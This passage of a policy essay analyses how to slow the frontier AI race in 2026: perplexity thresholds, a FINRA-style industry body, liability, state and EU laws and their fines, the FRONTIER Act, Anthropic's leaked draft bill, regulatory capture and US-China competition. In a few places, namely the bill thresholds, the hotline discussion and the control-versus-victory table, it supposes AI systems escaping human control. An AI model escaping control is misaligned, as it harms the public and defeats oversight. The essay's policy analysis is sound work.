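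Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. If one company's method produces 10 percent more tokens from the same text, and its model predicts the whole text equally well, its log-perplexity is about 9 percent lower. A score of 0.76 becomes 0.69, enough to move a model from the level of the mathematical breakthroughs into the range where Pachocki expects the next transformation. Regulators could largely solve this by measuring per character instead of per token. They would still need a common set of test texts that no company had trained on, and OpenAI's rivals can't use its private code.

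These problems make perplexity unsuitable as the only trigger for a binding rule. It is more useful for showing whether one company's progress is speeding up, since changes within a family of models are easier to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but criticises the company for not naming a specific alternative. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

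### An industry body under government supervision

Legislators could also leave the technical details to the industry and supervise it. Thomas suggests copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a private body funded by the brokerage industry, but membership is compulsory and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or ban it permanently.

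Under one proposal for AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending to join an industry body. Using several criteria would make it harder for a company to stay just outside the rules. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors, and company staff would help write the rules.

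Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it, and poor results could block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose fines.

This structure would solve two problems with voluntary agreements. Every frontier developer would have to join, and a law would protect members from antitrust suits. It could also react faster than Congress. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and the government then has 60 days to reverse them. A similar process would be useful for AI tests, which can go out of date within months.

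A company that did more than a binding rule required would still bear the extra expense alone, so Thomas goes too far in claiming that under such a rule no company would face a competitive disadvantage for investing in safety. The claim that competition left Anthropic no choice but to drop its promise to pause also overstates the pressure, as the training pauses later in 2026 showed.

An industry body for AI developers would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more influence than a typical brokerage firm has. With so few companies, a supervising agency could watch each one closely, but it would need experts who understood the technology well enough to overrule them. Otherwise the companies would in effect be regulating themselves with the force of law.

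Most of the rules Thomas suggests require safeguards, such as outside audits, public safety protocols and spending a minimum share of revenue on safety. Minimum testing periods would delay releases, but the body would slow research only if its members or the agency wanted it to. In the pacing model, companies prefer to race when the hazard is low, and a body run partly by those companies would be unlikely to stop them.

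### Liability and insurance

A liability rule lets companies decide how fast to develop AI but makes them pay for the harm they cause others. It doesn't require anyone to define dangerous capabilities in advance. It suits accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim is known and the developer can afford the damages.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes that would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $5 billion. It would reject a $10 billion safety measure that eliminated the risk, even though the measure would be worth twice its price to society.

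Courts could correct this by awarding very large damages for near misses, while the company can still pay. Thomas objects that someone would first have to define a near miss and set the damages, either in a statute that would be hard to update or through years of court decisions.

Compulsory insurance could also make companies pay for risk in advance, through their premiums. But private insurers have trouble covering catastrophes. According to Thomas, the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. The government provides further cover for nuclear accidents. Cyber insurers took decades to persuade customers to install updates promptly and use more than a password to log in. Insurers would find it much harder to judge an unreleased AI model whose developer keeps most of the details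 secret.

Neither instrument removes the prize for winning. In Gan's scenario, that prize kept the race dangerous even when companies had to account for all the hazard they caused. Higher premiums might slow a company somewhat, but one that expects to win an enormous market can pay them.

Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and does not think complying with the rules should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. If compliance were a complete defence, a company would have no financial reason to address dangers the rules had missed, and the rules are likely to miss some in a field that changes this quickly.

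## Laws, bills and the charge that they protect large firms

By December 2026, frontier developers had to obey laws in Europe and California, and New York's was weeks from taking effect. These laws mainly require companies to write down their risks and precautions. None limits how fast a company can develop AI, and most of the fines are tiny compared with what a frontier developer earns.

### Laws already passed

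The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Developers that offer such models in Europe have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model also has to test it, assess and reduce severe risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and order them to withdraw a model.

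The Act covers every frontier developer that wants European customers, wherever the company is based, and the argument from competition depends on rules with that kind of reach. But the Act probably does little to slow developers down. It sets no minimum time for testing, and the code of practice that most leading developers have signed lets each company choose the level of risk it will accept. A company in a hurry can also release a model in the United States first.

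California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, its thresholds and requirements are close to California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a third law in 2026, which adds outside audits.

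A company can comply with the Californian law while disclosing little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose published framework describes its precautions only in brief and general terms. A vague framework is also safer for the company, because the state can penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks. The law would not stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause, since a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

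### Fines and the gain from an earlier release

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day. If a new model raised revenue by 5 percent, a company of that size would bring in about $9.2 million more by releasing it one day earlier.

| Law | Largest fine | Earlier release that brings in as much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Under 3 hours |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 8 hours |
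| AI Act, fine based on 2025 revenue | About $170 million | 18 days |
| AI Act, fine based on 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | More than 5 months |

The AI Act caps fines for these developers at 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2025 estimate treats Anthropic's third quarter as typical of that year, and the 2026 estimate assumes that the fourth quarter only matches the third. Because the cap depends on the previous year's revenue, it lags far behind the gains of a company growing this fast.

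The comparison is rough because the 5 percent is an assumption, extra revenue is not all profit, and a single release could break a law in several ways. But even ten violations of SB 53 would cost only about as much as one day's gain. Only the European fine is large enough to outweigh the gain from a substantially earlier release, provided the Commission is likely to detect the violation and willing to impose a fine near the maximum.

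These fines also apply to missing safeguards and documents rather than to haste, so a developer that files everything on time can release as early as it likes. The laws may still help companies that would be careful if they knew their rivals were being careful, because each company can now read the others' frameworks.

### The order and the export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models for hacking ability. The government would get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and companies that stayed out would face no penalty. If taking part delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would cost a company like Anthropic about $280 million on the assumption above, giving a rival that declined a large advantage.

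On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to the model. In practice, Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public altogether. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, reports that the controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until July 1.

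If those models would have added 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue at the time, the 19 days cost it about $120 million, or 120 times SB 53's largest fine for a violation. Defying the order would have been riskier still, because a company that breaks export controls can owe twice the value of the transaction, and people who break them deliberately can go to prison.

This shows that a government can stop a release quickly. But the order restrained one company and left its rivals free to win its customers, so it did nothing about the pressure to race. Bullock objects that officials improvised, on a doubtful legal basis and without due process for Anthropic. A developer that fears the same treatment might test more carefully before a release, or tell the government less about what its models can do.

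### The main safety bill

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on July 23. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, as set out in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office:

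| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside body assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

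Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test includes harm to people outside the company, which it would have little reason to count if it decided for itself. The test could also let a very useful model pass despite a considerable risk.

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a company of Anthropic's size, the maximum fine would outweigh the gain only if the model added less than about 0.5 percent to revenue. A daily fine is still a large change from the state laws, which let a company pay once and then carry on.

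The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The fine for ignoring an order would be up to $10 million a day, enough to outweigh the gain from a model that adds 5 percent to revenue. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, and executives would probably worry more about prosecution than about the fine.

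This power covers internal use, so a company could not keep a suspended model for its own research. But it applies only in emergencies, so two companies could race each other for years under the FRONTIER Act as long as neither created an imminent risk that officials recognised in time.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds, so the critics were objecting to other parts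 of the draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When the government must prove its case | At a hearing, if the developer asks for one | Before the court blocks anything |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Officials write them and can update them | Officials cannot set any |

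Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

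Bullock applied the competition argument to auditors, predicting that without licences they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on automated AI research. Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, since officials had taken its models off the market four months earlier without a hearing. But a company can protect itself from arbitrary officials without letting auditors certify themselves. On the assumption used above, each month of a court case would be worth about $280 million to a developer whose model stayed on sale, although courts can act within days in an emergency.

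Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite its draft bill's section on state laws, which was "not precise enough". He said the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the company's ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. That seems right, because a legislator who receives a weak draft from the company best known for safety has little reason to ask for more.

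### Sanders's ban and the fight over state laws

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. His proposal, as Berkowitz describes it, would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. If the government could enforce the ban, it would slow American companies and also remove their reward for winning the race, since they couldn't sell the systems they were racing to build. The ban would also sacrifice the benefits of such systems, and it would not by itself restrict developers abroad.

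In September, Senate negotiators were working on a third approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

Attempts to override state AI laws have changed a good deal since 2025. A Senate proposal that year would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and replaced their laws with almost nothing. Amodei opposed it, arguing that ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans then tried to attach an override to a defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. The White House still argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate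 phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

In 2026 the sponsors of a federal override of state AI laws began to offer federal duties in exchange. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override even a Californian law requiring companies to summarise their training data. Bullock judged that the draft did more harm than good for this reason, but would have welcomed a trade in which Congress replaced the state laws on catastrophic risk and left the rest alone, which is close to what the July bill does.

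California can already regulate the American frontier developers because they all do business there, so a federal law isn't needed just to cover them. Bullock's better argument for a federal law is that a federal agency could write detailed rules, license auditors and hire experts on a scale no state can match. If Congress replaced state laws with weaker federal ones, developers would share a looser set of rules than before.

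By December 2, Congress had passed none of these bills. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### The capture charge

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Capture can also happen because leading companies help write the rules, and because a slowdown may preserve their lead.

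A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Suppose that compliance costs every company $10 million a year. That is half the AI budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year on AI, but only 0.3 percent of the AI budget of a company that spends $3.3 billion. Investors would have less reason to back the start-up, and the large company would have one fewer competitor.

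Leading companies know more than legislators about how to test a model, so legislators need their help. A company can recommend the tests it already runs, and a law that requires those tests then costs the company nothing extra and raises its rivals' costs.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. If a law makes everyone develop at half speed, a follower three months behind needs six months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Capability thresholds narrow the lead, since the follower can catch up while the leader waits. A cap on the share of computing power that goes to research would favour whichever company has the most computers.

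### Who would pay

Most of the laws and bills exempt the start-ups that Sacks has in mind. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs no framework or audit until it has spent $1 billion in three years. At that level, a cost of $10 million a year is about 3 percent of its AI spending. This is a real disadvantage against a company ten times larger, so the charge is partly valid for second-tier developers trying to catch up. But their models could soon reach the frontier, so it is hard to exempt them from a rule meant to cover frontier models.

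Sacks's objection is stronger against thresholds that depend on computing power alone. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the complaint that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations was about one-hundredth of what leading models use. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. A fixed cost of $10 million would be a heavy burden on a company whose training run cost $14 million.

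Custom models are a harder case because the FRONTIER Act counts the operations in a model's original training as well as those in any later substantial modification. A small business that heavily modified a very large downloadable model might count as a frontier developer, depending on how regulators read the definition. It would have to report on the model but would not need an audit. Legislators could exempt small businesses, but safety advocates worry about these models because anyone who modifies one can also remove its safeguards.

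Good estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers are scarce. For ordinary high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, a study for the European Commission (Renda et al., 2021) estimated that a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A serious assessment of a frontier model would cost far more, but probably still only a small fraction of the cost of training the model.

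Some of the largest safety costs also grow with the size of the business. The computing cost of monitoring like OpenAI's rises with use, so a company that runs a tenth as many models pays about a tenth as much. Waiting periods cost more for companies with higher sales. Sacks's argument therefore applies much less to monitoring and waiting periods than to paperwork, audits and specialist staff.

### What the companies have lobbied for

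Large AI companies have mostly opposed strict safety laws, which they should have supported if they saw such laws mainly as a way to keep out small rivals. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. But a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that the Act should not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

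In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Small companies were largely exempt, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and a year later Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

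People at the leading companies have also spent money against supporters of regulation. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend millions on advertisements against Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he wants federal rules instead of state ones, but they make the call weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a strict law.

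OpenAI proposed a federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements or assessors on which the safety rules would depend.

Anthropic's public position in June was stricter than its private draft that leaked in October. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted fines tied to global revenue and state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict. The draft would have overridden state laws in return for a federal system that its critics considered weaker than the existing bill. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a power to block training.

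This record suggests that a law too weak to restrain the leading companies is a greater danger than one so strict that it crushes their small competitors. Both are forms of capture, but a weak law can be more useful to a large company, because the company can cite it as proof that the government is already dealing with the problem.

### Who should decide

Karpf raises this second danger. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf therefore argues that Anthropic should not shape the rules at all. Sacks wants fewer rules, whereas Karpf wants the government to write and enforce them. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

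Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose enormous fines. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

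A law could meet part of this objection by paying evaluators from a levy on the industry, letting a regulator assign them, and making them wait before joining a company they had assessed. The government would still need the companies' knowledge. Karpf's objection is best read as an argument about who should write the law, and it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

### What self-interest proves

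On the day of Amodei's first essay, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". A few days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* made a similar point, noting that no company had named a model it would delay.

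A company's refusal to slow down alone is only weak evidence that it is insincere. According to the argument from competition, slowing down alone puts a company at a large disadvantage and achieves little, so a sincere company might refuse too. Suppose that a sincere company would slow down alone with a probability of 30 percent and an insincere one with a probability of 10 percent. An observer who started at even odds should lower the chance of sincerity only to 44 percent after seeing no slowdown, but raise it to 75 percent after seeing one. A voluntary delay is therefore more informative than its absence. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model partly meets the challenge.

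The argument also predicts that companies will support regulation out of self-interest, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma should want a common rule, but a cartel would want one too. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe alliances between principled and self-interested supporters of a law. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. The bootleggers' support was a reason to look closely at how the law worked and whom it exempted, but it did not make the Baptists wrong about alcohol.

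Anyone can check whether one company's restraint would lower the hazard, or whether a threshold exempts start-ups, without trusting the person who raised the point. Sacks has his own interests as an investor in technology companies, but they do not weaken his argument about fixed costs.

A company's motives matter more when it asks people to take its word. Outsiders cannot easily check how dangerous an unreleased model is, how much a safeguard costs, or whether publishing a finding would help rivals. A company may therefore exaggerate the danger if it wants a rule, or the cost if it wants to avoid one. Regulators who can inspect the models and accounts have less need to guess whether a company is exaggerating.

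## Rules in one country and competitors abroad

A regulator can inspect only the companies its government has power over. If the United States made all its developers slow down, Chinese developers could continue at full speed, and the American companies would all lose ground to them. Leavy (2026) makes this objection bluntly in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The objection applies the argument from competition to countries, since a country that slows down alone may be in much the same position as a careful company among careless rivals.

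### How far countries resemble companies

In the two-company example, A could be the United States and B China. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, both race. If only one of them slowed down, dangers that depend on the most capable models, wherever they are developed, would remain.

Governments count more of the harm than companies do, because they have to answer for the deaths of their own citizens. But the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and China about 17 percent, so even together their governments might ignore most of the victims of a global catastrophe.

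Winning also matters more to a country, because its military security is at stake. A government may think losing to a hostile power would be nearly as bad as a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is high enmity, which leads teams to take more risk.

The largest difference is that no authority above the two countries can fine them. A treaty lasts only while each side prefers to stay in it, so it has some of the weakness of a voluntary agreement among companies. But governments have tools that companies lack. They can restrict a rival's supply of chips, spy on it, send inspectors under a treaty and retaliate through trade. They can also impose rules on foreign companies that want to sell in their market, as the European Union does, although these rules don't cover models that a Chinese developer builds for customers in China.

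### How long the American lead is

Amodei accepts much of the objection. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He fears that those projects would take risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

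Two recent estimates suggest that the lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On October 16, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

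Both estimates concern models that anyone can download, so neither directly measures the gap between American and Chinese developers. Raschka put the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models from either country.

A gap in months measures how long ago the leading models had the follower's current ability, so it depends on which ability is tested. General indexes average many tasks, including some on which all good models do well. Hacking often requires a long series of steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a 50-step attack 36 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it only 8 percent of the time.

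The timing of one release may also matter. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld because of its hacking ability, about six to seven months before Epoch AI's estimate. If downloadable models had not yet matched that jump in ability, the gap would have grown by a month every month. American companies also block many hacking requests, which leaves less for rivals to copy. The two estimates were made seven weeks apart, and one new release can narrow a gap of this size considerably.

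Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects to talking about a single lead, because one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories or builds better robots. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, although its best models are only months behind. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one country could attack computer networks that the other could not defend.

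### What three or seven months would allow

Suppose American and Chinese developers follow the same path, and the Chinese developers keep moving at full speed. If the American developers slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, their lead of *L* months disappears after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Speed of American developers | A 3-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 3 months | 7 months |
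| Half speed | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 28 months |

American developers will have given up three or seven months of progress by the time China catches up, however they spread out the slowdown. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, which is four to eight times as much as a three-month lead allows.

In Gan's most dangerous scenario, an extra month removes about 6 percent of the hazard. If each further month removed 6 percent of what was left, the chance of catastrophe would fall roughly from 75 percent to 68 percent with a three-month delay, 59 percent with a seven-month delay, and 27 percent with a two-year delay.

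For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a slowdown in one country cannot make the risk very small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making it very small would take many years and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China, which is close to Amodei's own limit.

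Lifland also estimates how much delay Amodei's proposals would cause. In his median estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improved model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The ranges around these medians are wide. A three-month lead would cover only the shorter median delay, while a seven-month lead would cover both.

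Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Still, a delay that hurts a company a lot may reduce a country's lead very little.

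### Export controls

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The department had used the same kind of power against Anthropic's models in June. According to AsiaOne, the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is still the most advanced China can buy under licence.

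If export controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, American developers could move at half speed for a year before losing a three-month lead. If American developers also moved at three-quarters speed, the lead would never shrink. Export controls can therefore make a domestic slowdown easier to sustain, even though politicians often defend them as a way to win a race.

Export controls on chips work less well if Chinese developers can make their own chips or copy American models. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips while it tried to build its own. In September three US agencies accused Chinese developers, including Kimi's maker Moonshot AI, of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies said this had been happening since "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese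 government probably knew. China rejected the accusation.

Copying makes it harder for the leader to extend its lead by racing, because the follower soon gets part of each advance. It also weakens the objection to slowing down, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed. If Chinese developers slowed half as much as American ones, cutting American progress to half speed would cut Chinese progress to three-quarters speed, and a three-month American lead would last a year. No one has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

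Anthropic, in two scenarios for 2028, argues that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could give democracies a commanding lead, and that without them China will be close to the frontier. The company has a commercial interest in both policies because they hold back its competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* charges more broadly that technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China because it served them. It cites an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These interests are a reason to check the claim of a race carefully, but the gap between American and Chinese models is short regardless of who promoted the claim.

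### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI development. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep that lead. In Shenzhen on November 19 he said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", using his preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

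China did not welcome Amodei's essay either, and dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. The essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, and the Chinese government may have been reacting to that rather than to the idea of slower development. A plan that asks China to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips could easily look to Beijing like a plan to keep it behind.

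China does regulate AI, and some Chinese developers face more checks before release than American companies do. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion have also needed a government security assessment. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated material. A non-binding safety framework that Chinese officials revised that month discusses the loss of human control over AI. The 2023 rules do little to slow research, however, because they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

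The objection also affects countries outside the race. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If every government took this position and waited for the others, none would regulate.

### What a victory is worth if no one keeps control

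Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, yet he assumes in discussing China that they will obey whichever government has them. Which country wins would hardly matter if the winner could not control its AI.

Suppose a country that races has a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence before its rival, and that whoever builds it in a hurry keeps control of it half the time. If the country paces itself instead, its chance of coming first falls to 60 percent, but if it does come first, it keeps control 70 percent of the time.

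| | It wins and keeps control | Its rival wins and keeps control | No one keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It races** | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **It paces itself** | 42% | 20% | 38% |

Pacing lowers the country's chance of a controlled victory by three percentage points and makes a controlled victory by its rival much more likely, but it also lowers the chance that no one keeps control by 12 points. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control should race, and one that thinks a rival's victory would be clearly better than losing control should probably pace itself. These numbers are invented, and pacing would look worse if the extra time did little for safety. The case for racing therefore depends on two separate judgements, about how bad a rival's victory would be and how much the extra time would improve safety.

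A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if the Chinese government thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### What governments have agreed so far

After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called the technology AI.

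Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the US and China would use their dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent added that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

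A hotline between two countries could stop one from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. Both would benefit without slowing their work on AI, so a hotline agreement is much easier to keep than a limit on how fast they develop it.

Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls between Washington and Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan. The current defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, but an AI agent could spread through computer networks in far less time.

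Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think the US and China can keep talking if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both see some practical value in it, as with their existing talks on military safety at sea. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control deal, and would leave out export controls. This narrow scope would help the talks continue, but it would exclude most of what determines the speed of the race.

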